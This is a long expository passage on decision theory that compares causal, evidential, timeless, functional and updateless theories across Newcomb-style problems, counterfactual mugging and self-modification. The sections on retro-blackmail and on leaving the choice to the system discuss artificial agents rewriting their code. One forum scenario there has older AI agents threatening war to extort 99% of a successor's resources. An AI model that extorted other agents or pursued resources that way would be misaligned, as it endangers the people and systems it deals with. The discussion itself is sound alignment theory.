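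Yudkowsky adds that a causal decision theorist who is only watching doesn't make this mistake. In his example, Bob has seen a thousand games and confidently predicts that the box will be full when another player takes only that box. On his own turn, he treats the contents as independent of the choice, an exception he makes only for himself. Yudkowsky then gives Bob a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100, at five for one, that the opaque box is full. If the box was full in 63 of the last 100 games and Bob uses that figure, the bet seems to be worth 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215. He presses the button, but the predictor has foreseen that he would take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and he leaves with $900.

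Bob can avoid this loss by predicting that he will take both boxes and lowering his probability that the opaque one is full. Some versions of CDT, including one by James Joyce, include a step like this. So the example doesn't refute CDT, but it shows that a CDT agent needs a good forecast of its own decision before making it.

A TDT agent faces a different temptation. Once she has followed the reasoning, she knows that she will take one box and is nearly sure that the million is there, so she may want to take the thousand as well. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reply that she has to ask what would happen if she took both. To answer, she supposes that her computation returned "both", and on that supposition the opaque box is probably empty. She needn't believe that any signal travels back in time.

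### Predictors that are sometimes wrong

Most predictors won't have a perfect copy. For these, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from C to the forecast and assigns it a probability. If the forecast matches C nine times in ten, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, the same as under EDT.

The agent may also be unsure whether the predictor's method has anything to do with her computation. Let s be the probability that its model shares her computation. Otherwise it guesses in some unrelated way, and it guesses "one box" with probability b whatever she does. Then:

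T(one box) = 1,000,000s + 1,000,000b(1 − s)

T(both) = 1,000 + 1,000,000b(1 − s)

The second term is the same in both lines, so she should take one box if 1,000,000s is more than 1,000, which means there is more than one chance in a thousand that the predictor is running her computation. For other sums of money, s has to be greater than the visible prize divided by the hidden one.

How a predictor came to be accurate matters in TDT, because a good record alone does not show that its prediction depends on C. Suppose a predictor is right nine times in ten because it tests for a gene that one-boxers tend to carry. An EDT agent who can't detect the gene in herself takes one box, since doing so is evidence that she has the gene and that the opaque box is full. A TDT agent takes both boxes, because her genes do not depend on C.

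### The chewing-gum case

The same reasoning tells a TDT agent to chew gum. Let g be her probability of carrying the dangerous gene. No arrow runs from C to the gene, so g is the same whichever output she supposes:

Risk of death if C is "chew" = 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g)

Risk of death if C is "abstain" = 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g)

If g is one half, the risk is 48.5% for chewing and 55% for abstaining, and chewing is safer at every other value of g too. EDT recommended abstaining only because it used 0.9 for g when calculating the risk of chewing and 0.1 when calculating the risk of abstaining.

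But the gene must affect people's choices somehow, or chewers wouldn't carry it more often than others do. Yudkowsky points out that if everybody who had read the medical studies followed CDT, they would all chew, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. To keep the correlation between the gene and chewing, he imagines that people without the gene follow EDT and abstain, while the gene makes its carriers run a different computation that outputs "chew".

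The gene then determines which computation a person runs but not what that computation outputs, just as choosing which sum to enter into a calculator doesn't change the answer to that sum. A carrier who imagines her computation returning "abstain" must therefore imagine all the other carriers abstaining too. Abstaining would then no longer be evidence of good genes, and more carriers would get abscesses.

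The three theories now compare as follows, with EDT applied in the simple way, without the tickle defence:

| | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, when the agent imagines choosing differently | Changes | Stays fixed | Changes |
| Gene, when she imagines choosing differently | Changes | Stays fixed | Stays fixed |
| Boxes taken | One | Both | One |
| Gum | Abstain | Chew | Chew |

### What takes the place of binding

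If the predictor is right nine times in ten, TDT values one-boxing at the moment of choice at $799,000 more than two-boxing. CDT gives the same advantage to binding oneself to one-box before the forecast. A TDT agent already has the disposition that a CDT agent with enough warning would pay to acquire, so she gains nothing by binding herself.

A TDT agent also needs no advance warning of the problem. A binding can't influence a forecast made before it takes effect, but TDT has no moment at which it takes effect. The agent may learn of the problem only when she sees the boxes, and the forecast may be years old, as long as it came from a good enough model of the computation she is now running.

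Yudkowsky and Soares count it in favor of their approach that an agent need not bind itself in advance, since doing so takes foresight and often resources. They hold that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. Causal decision theorists accept that the commitment is rational but deny that the act is rational without it.

A TDT agent still needs to bind itself in some cases. Suppose a predictor can't tell how anyone reasons, but checks a public register and fills the box for people who have signed a contract to take only that box. The forecast then depends on the contract and not on what the agent would decide at the boxes, so a TDT agent needs to sign just as much as a CDT agent does.

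### Counterfactual mugging

TDT falls short in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after heads. She knows these rules. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the money.

Before the toss, she would have wanted to be someone who pays. With a perfect predictor, that disposition has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A CDT agent who knew about the setup in advance would bind herself to pay if she could do so before the prediction.

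Now let a TDT agent see the coin and update on it in the usual way, so that heads has probability 1 and tails has probability 0. C is the output of her computation when someone asks her for the money. The predictor would have forecast that same output after tails, so supposing that C is "pay" does change what would have happened in that case. But the case no longer carries any weight:

T(pay) = 1 × (−100) + 0 × 10,000 = −100

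T(refuse) = 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0

So she refuses. Her diagram contains the right link, but it leads only to a possibility that she has ruled out.

Transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker are less of a problem for TDT, because what the agent sees in those cases depends on C. Even if she sees a million dollars in the box, supposing that C outputs "both" gives her an empty box, as long as she lets the contents vary with the output she supposes. If she holds the contents fixed because she has seen them, she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The coin does not depend on C, so it stays heads whatever output she supposes.

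### Choosing without updating

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a procedure that leaves out the updating. He asks the reader to imagine being an algorithm, S, that receives a string X recording everything it remembers and perceives, and must return a string Y. The world is a program that runs S, and S may be unsure which of many programs the world is. For each possible Y, S works out how those programs would run if it returned Y when given X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility over all the programs, without setting the probability of some to zero and rescaling the rest.

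Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which S starts with $100. If S would pay, it ends with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If S would refuse, it ends with $100 either way, so S pays. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. Let x be the probability that it forecasts payment if S would pay, minus the probability that it forecasts payment if S would refuse. Paying then gains 5,000x − 50 dollars on average, which is positive when x is above 1%.

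S takes evidence into account even though it doesn't update on it. In another of Dai's examples, S predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white ones, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the colour drawn. Its best output is 5/10 for red on the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for red on the second. An agent who updated would give the same numbers. S arrives at them because its answer after a red ball doesn't affect its score in the cases where the first ball was white. Updating and not updating lead to different choices only if what an agent does after one observation affects what happens to her in cases where she observes something else.

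Later writers called this proposal updateless decision theory. Like Meacham's cohesive decision theory, it is updateless, but it does not choose a whole policy. A policy assigns an act to every possible observation, whereas Dai's algorithm selects an act only for the input it has received. The difference matters when several copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in rooms numbered 1 and 2 and win a prize only if they press different buttons. If the agent in room 1 decides only what to do there, she needs to know what her copy will do in room 2, and the copy has the same problem. If she instead chooses a whole policy, she can pick "left in room 1, right in room 2", which works provided that both copies settle on the same policy.

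### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares combine these ideas in functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would have the best results. With C(x) for its output after an observation x, the rule is to maximise:

F(a) = Σ P(o | do(C(x) = a)) × u(o)

This is almost the formula for TDT. The main change is that the agent uses the observation x to pick which node to vary, such as C(full) or C(empty), but not to rule out cases.

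In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the second box if it forecasts that the agent will leave the thousand dollars behind on seeing both boxes full. Take a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and an agent who would take both boxes if the second were empty. If C(full) is "one box", she gets the million with probability 0.99 and otherwise finds the box empty and takes the thousand. If C(full) is "both", she gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise the thousand:

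F(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

F(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) takes one box, even though she can see the million. She also pays in counterfactual mugging, because she still assigns tails a probability of one half after seeing the coin land. So FDT, like any form of updateless choice, sometimes requires an agent to accept a loss she can already see.

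The other change is that Yudkowsky and Soares give the links in FDT's diagram a general name, *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on its output, whether or not one affects the other. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who writes down what a calculator shows would write something else if the calculator showed something else. Coincidence doesn't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses whole policies, though they say that this matters only in some problems with several agents.

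They also offer a better test of EDT than the gum problem. In the usual story about a gene or a lesion, the agent must not know her own desires, and they recommend that philosophers stop using it. Their replacement, from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein, begins with a rumour that the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay.

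An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is proof that she has no termites. The tickle defence doesn't change this, since the calculation is the same even if she knows her own mind perfectly. But the letter has no effect on the termites. If t is the probability that she has them, an agent who would pay loses $1,000 with probability 1 − t without reducing her risk of termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, the first because paying after the letter has come wouldn't get rid of any termites, and the second because being someone who pays would bring her the letter only when the house was sound.

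### Supposing what a computation does not return

Under all these theories, an agent must suppose that her computation returned each option in turn, but it can return only one of them. If it returns "one box", it does so necessarily, just as 6,288 + 1,048 necessarily equals 7,336, and there is no possible world in which it returns "both boxes". Classical logic can't show what would follow if it did, because anything follows from a contradiction. The agent needs another way to work out what would be different if the impossible were true, and there is no agreed account of how to do that.

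Yudkowsky accepts that a TDT agent imagines impossible worlds, including every world where she chooses something other than what she will actually choose. He argues that this is defensible because she doesn't know which worlds are impossible until she has finished deciding. The CDT agent facing the boxes, by contrast, imagines that she and her exact copy choose differently, which she can already see is inconsistent.

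This defence is weaker for an agent who can foresee her own choice, as anyone who understands TDT can in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky answers that she doesn't strictly know her decision as long as she admits any chance that more thinking would change it. That may make the supposition permissible, but it doesn't specify what she should change when she makes it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of functional decision theory, compared with causal decision theory, is that it lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason about a decision function giving an output it doesn't actually give. They considered having the agent imagine that she used a different function, which would at least be possible. But the predictor modelled the function she actually uses. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if her actual function behaved like the different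 one, which raises the same problem again.

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) argue that the difficulty of reasoning about what would follow if a function had a different output is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. Defenders also argue that an FDT agent doesn't need a general theory. She needs to know only how things such as forecasts would differ if her function had a different output, and people are already fairly good at this. The mathematical example is less helpful than it seems, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent may be all but certain what she will do. The second argument is stronger, because a person who asks "what would he have expected of me if I were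 going to refuse?" seems to understand the question and often gets the answer right.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that CDT has a similar problem. If the world is deterministic, an agent can physically perform only one act, yet CDT still requires her to imagine performing others. This fairly answers anyone who says that FDT agents are deluded about what they control. But it doesn't make the theories equal, because Pearl has explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. No such method exists for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding one may be the largest open problem for their theory. Their formula takes the diagram as given, so an agent can use it only once she knows what depends on her function's output, and most of the dispute about Newcomb's problem is about what does depend on it.

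The best reason FDT's defenders have for accepting the problems with its suppositions is that CDT's suppositions have problems too. Suppose a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting for him there. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to him, and for $1 he can buy a coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee, which would give him an even chance of living. Under CDT, he treats Death's location as fixed while he varies his own, so whatever he thinks Death will do, one of the two cities already seems to offer at least an even chance. He turns down the coin, although he knows that without it he is certain to die. Under FDT, he supposes that Death's prediction changes with his decision, so he buys the coin.

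### When two systems run the same computation

The agent also has to know where to draw the arrows. Strictly, a computation includes its inputs, so if Andy is in a room with green walls and the predictor's copy is in a blue one, they are running different computations. Yudkowsky says the colour makes no difference as long as Andy doesn't know that green marks the real room. The predictor could run a million copies in rooms of every colour except green, find that 999 in a thousand take one box, and predict that Andy will too.

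The two processes don't have to follow the same steps either. The young Gauss, told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, saw at once that the answer was 5,050, and a predictor may find a similar short cut to Andy's choice. If the two processes provably give the same answer, Yudkowsky lets them share a node. If they only probably do, he draws an arrow between them with a probability on it. He calls this "somewhat ad-hoc" and thinks such diagrams are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics. Dai avoids asking whether two computations are the same, because he counts any logical relation to S, including that of a program that returns only the first bit of S's output. But S then has to detect all these relations, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" without specifying how it works.

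Altair says that deciding where to put the nodes, and with what probabilities, "is not yet an algorithmic process". There may not always be a fact about which function a machine computes. If a machine prints the digits of a product in reverse order, we can describe it as multiplying and displaying the result backwards, or as correctly computing a different function.

People have found partial answers for players that are computer programs and can read each other's code. Altair recounts that in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz presented a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if its opponent has the same source code. It defects if even one line differs. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev considered a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. He showed that two such programs will cooperate with each other, even if their code differs, given enough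 time to search for proofs. Here a proof takes the place of the arrow. The program is not quite a TDT agent, though, because it also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, whereas a TDT agent would defect.

How precisely a TDT agent needs to define sameness of computation depends on the stakes. With the usual sums in Newcomb's problem, she takes one box if there is more than one chance in a thousand that the predictor runs her computation, so a rough idea of sameness is good enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Let s be the probability that the opponent's choice depends on C. If it does, cooperating gains the agent 1, and if it doesn't, defecting gains her 1, so she should cooperate only if s is above one half. Two people who have read the same books and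 reason in broadly similar ways could reasonably disagree about whether s is 0.4 or 0.6, and TDT gives them no method for deciding which is right.

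## What a causal agent would turn itself into

A CDT agent who expects to meet a predictor has a reason to rewrite her decision procedure, but even with access to her own code she would not turn herself into a TDT agent. Although a TDT agent gets the million without any rewriting, the CDT agent has to choose her new procedure by CDT's standard, and by that standard TDT is not the best one available. The choice between the theories therefore matters more than it would if anyone who started with the wrong one could correct the mistake.

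Forum writers call the agent she would become "Son-of-CDT". A plainer name is the causal successor. It takes one box in Newcomb problems where the rewrite could have influenced the forecast, and both boxes in the rest.

### The exception for earlier predictions

Suppose the agent can rewrite herself in any way at 7 a.m. She considers two procedures. The first is to take only the opaque box in every Newcomb problem. The second is to take both boxes if the predictor examined her before 7 a.m., and only the opaque box otherwise.

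If the predictor examines her after 7 a.m., both procedures make the same choice and earn the same money. If it examined her earlier, CDT treats the contents of the box as fixed, because nothing she writes now can influence an examination that is already over. Let q be her probability that the million is there:

U(plain) = 1,000,000q

U(with the exception) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

The exception is therefore worth $1,000 each time it applies, whatever q is. This is the usual argument for two-boxing, but the agent now uses it to choose a rule instead of a box.

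Now suppose she will face ten Newcomb problems with a perfect predictor, which examined her before 7 a.m. for three of them and will examine her afterwards for the other seven. Three kinds of agent would earn the following:

| | Three earlier predictions | Seven later predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent who never rewrites herself | $3,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Causal successor | $3,000 | $7,000,000 | $7,003,000 |
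| TDT agent | $3,000,000 | $7,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

The CDT agent can work out this table for herself at 7 a.m. She knows that she will write the exception and that the predictor foresaw it, so she is sure the three boxes are empty. She values the rewrite with the exception at $7,003,000 and the plain one at $7,000,000. She does not expect the plain one to earn $10,000,000, because according to CDT, leaving out the exception would not put money into boxes that are already empty. She therefore writes the exception to gain $3,000, and finishes $2,997,000 behind the TDT agent.

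She would do better if she could not tell the two kinds of problem apart. Suppose she knows that three of the ten predictions are early but will never learn which three. She then needs one policy for all ten:

U(one box every time) = 7,000,000 + 3,000,000q

U(both boxes every time) = 10,000 + 3,000,000q

She would write a rule that always takes one box. The predictor would have foreseen this too, so she would collect the full $10,000,000. Yet CDT would have her pay up to $3,000 for a list of the dates, even though she would end up almost $3,000,000 poorer.

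Yudkowsky's forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says a CDT agent would modify itself into "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT", though the post only lists this as something he could show. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* says the modified agent would follow a logical decision theory (a family that includes TDT and FDT) for correlations that form after the modification, and CDT for correlations that formed before it.

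Arbital presents this description as what proponents generally think, not as a theorem. The description fits an agent who expects to face only decision-determined problems. An agent who expected problems like the Alphabetical Box would write a different procedure.

### A rewrite at seven and a scan at 6:59

Two commenters under Yudkowsky's post argued about whether CDT gives the agent a motive to write the exception. They imagined a predictor that reads her code at 6:59, one minute before she rewrites it.

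One of them held that there is no motive. A good enough predictor can tell from the old code that she will rewrite herself at seven and take one box from then on, so it will fill the box. The commenter added that every TDT agent must have come from something that did not follow TDT. An agent who used to follow CDT and then modified herself is no different in principle from an adult who follows TDT but did not understand it as a child.

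A CDT agent who rewrites her code at seven o'clock considers only what the rewrite will cause, and it cannot affect what the predictor did at 6:59. She calculates that an exception for predictions already made will bring her an extra thousand dollars, so she includes it. If she let the fact that the predictor knew she would change her code affect her choice, she would already be reasoning as a TDT agent does and would not have needed the rewrite.

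The reply is correct about CDT's own rule. The agent can agree that the predictor foresees her rewrite, whatever it turns out to be. But this would give her a reason to leave out the exception only if she supposed that doing so would have changed the forecast, and CDT holds the earlier forecast fixed. She therefore keeps the exception, and the predictor, having foreseen this, leaves the box empty.

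The commenter who saw no motive later traced the disagreement to how one adds self-modification to CDT, which does not include it in its usual form. Perhaps the agent can only choose among whole theories and can't dictate what her successor will do in particular cases. If her only options are to keep CDT or adopt TDT, the ten problems look like this to her:

U(keep CDT) = 10,000 + 3,000,000q

U(adopt TDT) = 7,000,000 + 3,000,000q

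She adopts TDT for the sake of the seven later predictions, and because the predictor foresaw this, she also gets the million in the three earlier ones. So the commenter was right about an agent with these few options. An agent who can write any procedure can also include the exception, and she ends up poorer because she does.

A similar objection came up in a discussion of machines that build other machines. One participant argued that a CDT agent that wanted as many paper clips as possible would hand control to a TDT successor, which would gain more resources. The argument assumed that starting up a new machine would make the predictor examine it and revise the forecast. If the predictor does so, the forecast is made after the new machine starts, and the exception doesn't apply. If the predictor relies on what it learned from the builder, the builder is in the same position as an agent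 rewriting herself. Arbital's *Son of CDT* gives the same answer for a successor that a CDT agent writes from scratch. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, and both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what she would build.

### Causal influence and the clock

The exception covers forecasts that the rewrite cannot influence, and "before 7 a.m." is only a convenient way to describe them. In one of Arbital's examples, the predictor makes its forecast at 9 a.m., two hours after the rewrite. The causal successor takes one box if the forecast relies on a scan from 8 a.m., but takes both if it relies on a scan from 6 a.m., because the rewrite cannot influence the earlier scan.

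Soares and Fallenstein have a case that separates influence from the clock more sharply. It keeps the payoffs of their earlier copying example (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects) and has four steps:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite herself.
2. Somebody copies her.
3. She and the copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves.
4. They play the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

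At step 1, as in the earlier example, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator. Suppose she misses that chance and arrives at step 3 still following CDT. The game is still to come, and neither player has decided anything about it. But the copy now exists separately, and what she does to her own code no longer affects it. If p is the probability that the copy will cooperate:

U(become a cooperator) = 2p

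U(stay as she is) = 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Whatever p is, staying as she is looks better by 1. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and get 1 each. If either had rewritten itself, the other would have too, since they run the same code in the same situation. CDT ignores this connection because it considers only what she can cause, and she lost her influence over the copy at step 2. A rule based on time instead of causation would let her act on the connection, because the copy's move is still in the future.

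Her preferences are the same at steps 1 and 3, and Soares and Fallenstein use this to explain what she would turn herself into. They argue that at any time *t*, CDT recommends becoming an agent who will always do what would have been best given the causal relations at *t*. Those relations include her influence over the copy if she rewrites herself at step 1, but not if she does so at step 3.

An agent who keeps CDT judges each choice by what she can influence when she makes it, and this can make her pay twice. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent who expects to be predicted at 7:30 pays an assistant $100 at 7:00 to threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the thousand dollars behind. If she unexpectedly gets the chance at 8:00, she pays another $100 to send the assistant away, even though she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. A causal successor installed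 at 7:00 would not pay to undo anything at 8:00, because it still judges its choices by what it could influence at 7:00.

According to Arbital, any agents the causal successor creates will also treat the original moment of installation as special. If the successor were asked at noon whether it wanted a different procedure, it would judge by the causal relations of 7 a.m. and find that it already has the best one. So it is reflectively consistent, although it earns $2,997,000 less than a TDT agent in the ten problems. Reflective consistency therefore isn't enough to show that a decision theory is right, and defenders of TDT need another reason to prefer their theory to the causal successor's.

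TDT does not always recommend following TDT. A comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a game in which an agent submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against TDT programs that can read the submitted code but cannot modify themselves. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Each TDT program assigns equal probability to meeting another TDT program and meeting the submitted one.

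If the agent submits a CDT program, a TDT opponent's expected payoff is 2.5 if it cooperates, because another TDT program would cooperate too, and only 1 if it defects. So it cooperates, and the CDT program defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT program would have got 5. An agent who follows TDT should therefore submit CDT. If she had to play in person and could rewrite herself, she should stop following TDT before playing.

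Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the class of problems for which he claims TDT is consistent, because the other programs respond to how the submitted program reaches its choice and not only to the choice. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might refuse to cooperate with any CDT program, to discourage people from submitting one, and called it an open problem which side effectively moves first. The game doesn't help the causal successor with earlier predictions, but it shows that neither theory is what every agent would choose to become.

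### Retro-blackmail

A causal successor loses money only in problems that began before its installation. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it is too optimistic to expect such problems to become rarer with time, because anyone who has the agent's original code can create a new problem of the same kind whenever they like.

They show this with a variation on their blackmail case. In the version described earlier, an agent could protect itself by becoming a refuser before the blackmailer got its code. Here an AI researcher has the *original* source code of a wealthy artificial agent, as it was before the agent made any changes to itself. He is honest and predicts very well. His virus, as before, would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent paid $100 million. Events then go as follows:

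1. The researcher gets the original code.
2. The agent, which knows all this, has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.
3. The researcher works out from the original code what the agent will have done at step 2 and whether it would pay. He is cautious, so he releases the virus only if he is confident that it would.
4. If the virus is out, the agent pays or refuses.

At step 4, an agent that follows CDT pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. At step 2, it has to decide whether to become an agent that would refuse. The researcher bases his forecast on the original code, which the rewrite can't affect, so CDT treats the probability that he will release the virus as fixed. Call that probability v. In millions of dollars:

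U(become a refuser) = −150v

U(stay as it is) = −100v

Refusing is worse by 50v, so the agent leaves itself as it is. The researcher sees from the code that it will reason this way, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the agent had been one that would rewrite itself at step 2, the researcher would have seen that and not released the virus, and the agent would have lost nothing.

The agent might pay to stay vulnerable. If it is certain that the researcher's model of it would turn down the rewrite, it sets v to 1 and values remaining a payer at $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to stop somebody from making it a refuser. Including the ransom, it would lose $149 million to avoid a change that a better reasoner would have made for free.

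Rewriting itself before the researcher gets hold of its original code doesn't help the agent, because the rewrite won't change that code. Soares and Fallenstein imagine the agent reasoning that the researcher will consult an "instance" of it, which will make its own decision. If that instance commits itself to refusing, the agent is safe whatever it does now. If the instance doesn't, the virus will come anyway, and it will be better to be able to pay. Either way, the agent gains nothing by committing itself. They contrast this with an agent that expects the instance to reach the same conclusion as itself, because the instance starts from the same code and considers the same question. That agent sees that if it commits itself, the instance will too, and the researcher will leave it alone.

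Choosing without updating isn't enough to solve the problem. In the ordinary blackmail case, the updateless CDT agent that Soares and Fallenstein consider refuses to pay even after seeing the virus, because its policy influences a blackmailer who reads its present code. In retro-blackmail it still pays, because the researcher reads the original code and the causal calculation gives −150v for refusing and −100v for paying, just as before. To refuse, the agent also has to suppose that the researcher's forecast would change along with its own output, as an FDT agent does.

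### Leaving the choice to the system

Soares and Fallenstein use the case to argue that people who build artificial agents should work out the right decision theory themselves, rather than rely on a sufficiently intelligent agent to find and correct the faults in its own procedure. They argue that such an agent would have reason to get better at hitting its present optimization target, but no reason to replace that target. An agent that starts with CDT doesn't regard its treatment of old predictions as a fault, so it won't correct that treatment. They conclude that builders need to give a system a satisfactory way of evaluating its options as well as the right preferences. They add that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons.

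Even a programmer who follows CDT has a reason not to give an agent CDT and let it work out the rest. In retro-blackmail, a programmer who is about to write the original code can influence what the researcher will read in it. Writing an agent that would pay will cause a loss of $100 million, while writing one that would refuse will cause no loss. The programmer has this reason even if, as a defender of CDT may reply, the agent does nothing wrong because it takes the option with the best effects at every step.

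How much this matters depends on whether anyone will ever have the original code, or equally good evidence of what the agent was like before it changed. In a forum discussion, one participant suggested that a successor's indifference to the past might be harmless, or even make it safer. Another answered that older artificial agents could exploit this indifference by modifying themselves to start a ruinous war with any descendant of CDT they met, unless it handed over 99% of its resources. They could foresee that the descendant would give in, because it would treat their modification as a fixed fact about the past.

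The first participant asked why this threat wouldn't work as well against any other kind of agent. Another replied that an updateless agent would take into account that the threat depends on a forecast of its response, but wasn't sure this would be enough, because nobody had fully specified the updateless theory. They also disagreed about how the older agent could know a stranger's code. A very powerful agent might reconstruct it from the laws of physics and the early state of the universe, but others doubted this, partly because quantum events appear to be random. The danger from strangers is therefore speculative, and it is much easier to see how a programmer, a former employee or a thief could have a copy of the original code.

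### Judging dispositions from an earlier moment

The causal successor loses on predictions made before its installation because it judges every choice from that moment. In 2002 the philosopher Justin Fisher proposed a theory that sets the moment separately for each problem and doesn't require the agent to have rewritten anything. He uses the term "critical point" for the last time before a choice when the agent would naturally have had an opportunity to shape her dispositions. On his view, she should choose as she would with the disposition that would have been best for her to have at that point.

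In Newcomb's problem, Fisher puts the critical point before the agent visits the predictor. A disposition to take one box would have had the best effects from then on, so she should take one box. In the chewing-gum case, which he discusses in a version about smoking, her disposition at the critical point has no effect on her genes, so she may as well chew. His theory agrees with TDT about both problems, although it uses only ordinary causal relations, evaluated from an earlier time.

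*Disposition-Based Decision Theory* revises an earlier version of the theory by the philosopher David Gauthier and compares the result with CDT. Fisher thinks appeals to intuition give no strong reason to prefer either theory. He defends his own by arguing that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality, which he treats as an empirical question.

The computer scientist Gary Drescher objected that the predictor might base its forecast on a record of the state of the universe made before the agent was born, perhaps a billion years ago. If the critical point has to fall within her life, it comes after the record was made, so no disposition she could have had at that point would have influenced the forecast. Under Fisher's theory, she should then take both boxes, as the causal successor would, and she gets only the thousand.

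A defender of Fisher's theory replied on the forum that this puts the critical point in the wrong place. Fisher requires it to come before anyone determines the contents of the opaque box, so in Drescher's case it must come before the record. The defender suggested treating the physical system that existed before the agent's birth as having its own dispositions, which later gave rise to hers, and asking which dispositions would have been best for that system. If necessary, the critical point could go at the beginning of time.

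This reply saves the answer but makes the theory less definite. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the last natural opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions also comes before the predictor fills the box, so Fisher can require both. In Drescher's case the two requirements conflict, and the theory needs a rule for which one to drop. Critics on the forum complained that it gives only informal guidance on where to place the critical point. The defender thought this suited agents with limited resources, who can save effort by ignoring most of the universe, whereas a TDT agent seems to have to look for related computations everywhere. But an agent can't tell how much of the past she can ignore until she knows what depended on her disposition, and TDT requires her to answer the same question when she draws her arrows.

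Moving the critical point back also fails if no earlier event influenced both parties. A forum participant proposed acting on whatever one would have wanted to commit to before the universe began. Another participant showed that a worry about logical connections like Soares and Fallenstein's applies here too. In the example, different species build two artificial agents soon after the universe begins, too far apart for any signal to pass between them. The agents later meet and play a prisoner's dilemma. Even if they happen to run the same code, neither's commitments could have affected the other, however early it made them. The first participant initially said that the agents should defect, but agreed that they should cooperate if they discovered that their code was identical. TDT can give that answer because it lets an agent suppose that both outputs change together, but a rule based only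 on the effects of earlier commitments cannot.

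## Whether such an agent penalises itself in being built

An agent can collect the predictor's million only if it is ready to leave a thousand dollars behind, and somebody has to make it ready. That may be a programmer, or the agent itself when it rewrites its procedure. A sceptic can object that this is an odd thing to do to an agent one wants to succeed:

1. To build an agent that predictors will reward, the builder must give it a disposition to lose money in the choice itself.
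2. The builder installs this disposition at the start, so the agent carries the loss from the start.
3. The reward depends on a predictor, who may never come, may misread the agent, or may have made the forecast already.
4. The builder has therefore accepted a certain loss in return for an uncertain gain.

CDT's defenders already think that one-boxing forfeits $1,000, and nobody can guarantee that the agent will meet a predictor. The argument's weak point is the inference that the agent will certainly suffer a loss because it certainly has the disposition.

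### Penalties that nobody pays

A contract that fines an agent $2,000 for taking both boxes is in force from the moment she signs it, but she pays nothing as long as she takes only one. Similarly, a disposition to leave $1,000 in the transparent box loses her no money until somebody offers her the boxes. If the predictor never comes, she misses the million but doesn't forgo the thousand, and the builder has lost only what it cost to install the disposition.

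Once she faces the boxes, she does give up the $1,000, but she never pays the fine. Yudkowsky grants that a CDT agent who had irrevocably resolved to take one box would afterwards wish she could take both. That wish is reasonable by CDT's standard, but the case for binding already subtracts the $1,000. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, a disposition to one-box raises the expected contents of the opaque box from $100,000 to $900,000. She gains $800,000 in expectation and gives up $1,000, for a net gain of $799,000.

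Dispositions to resist threats are more like the fine, because an agent known to refuse blackmail may never be threatened. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives the example of Donald, who could expose his blackmailer instead of paying her, which would badly harm them both. His readiness to do so does him no harm if it keeps her from threatening him.

This works only while the blackmailer predicts people correctly. Schwarz therefore imagines a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but not infallible, and who asks for only $1 to keep a ruinous secret. He thinks it would be insane to refuse, and says FDT requires the victim to refuse. A commenter replied that a victim following FDT would pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer made enough mistakes.

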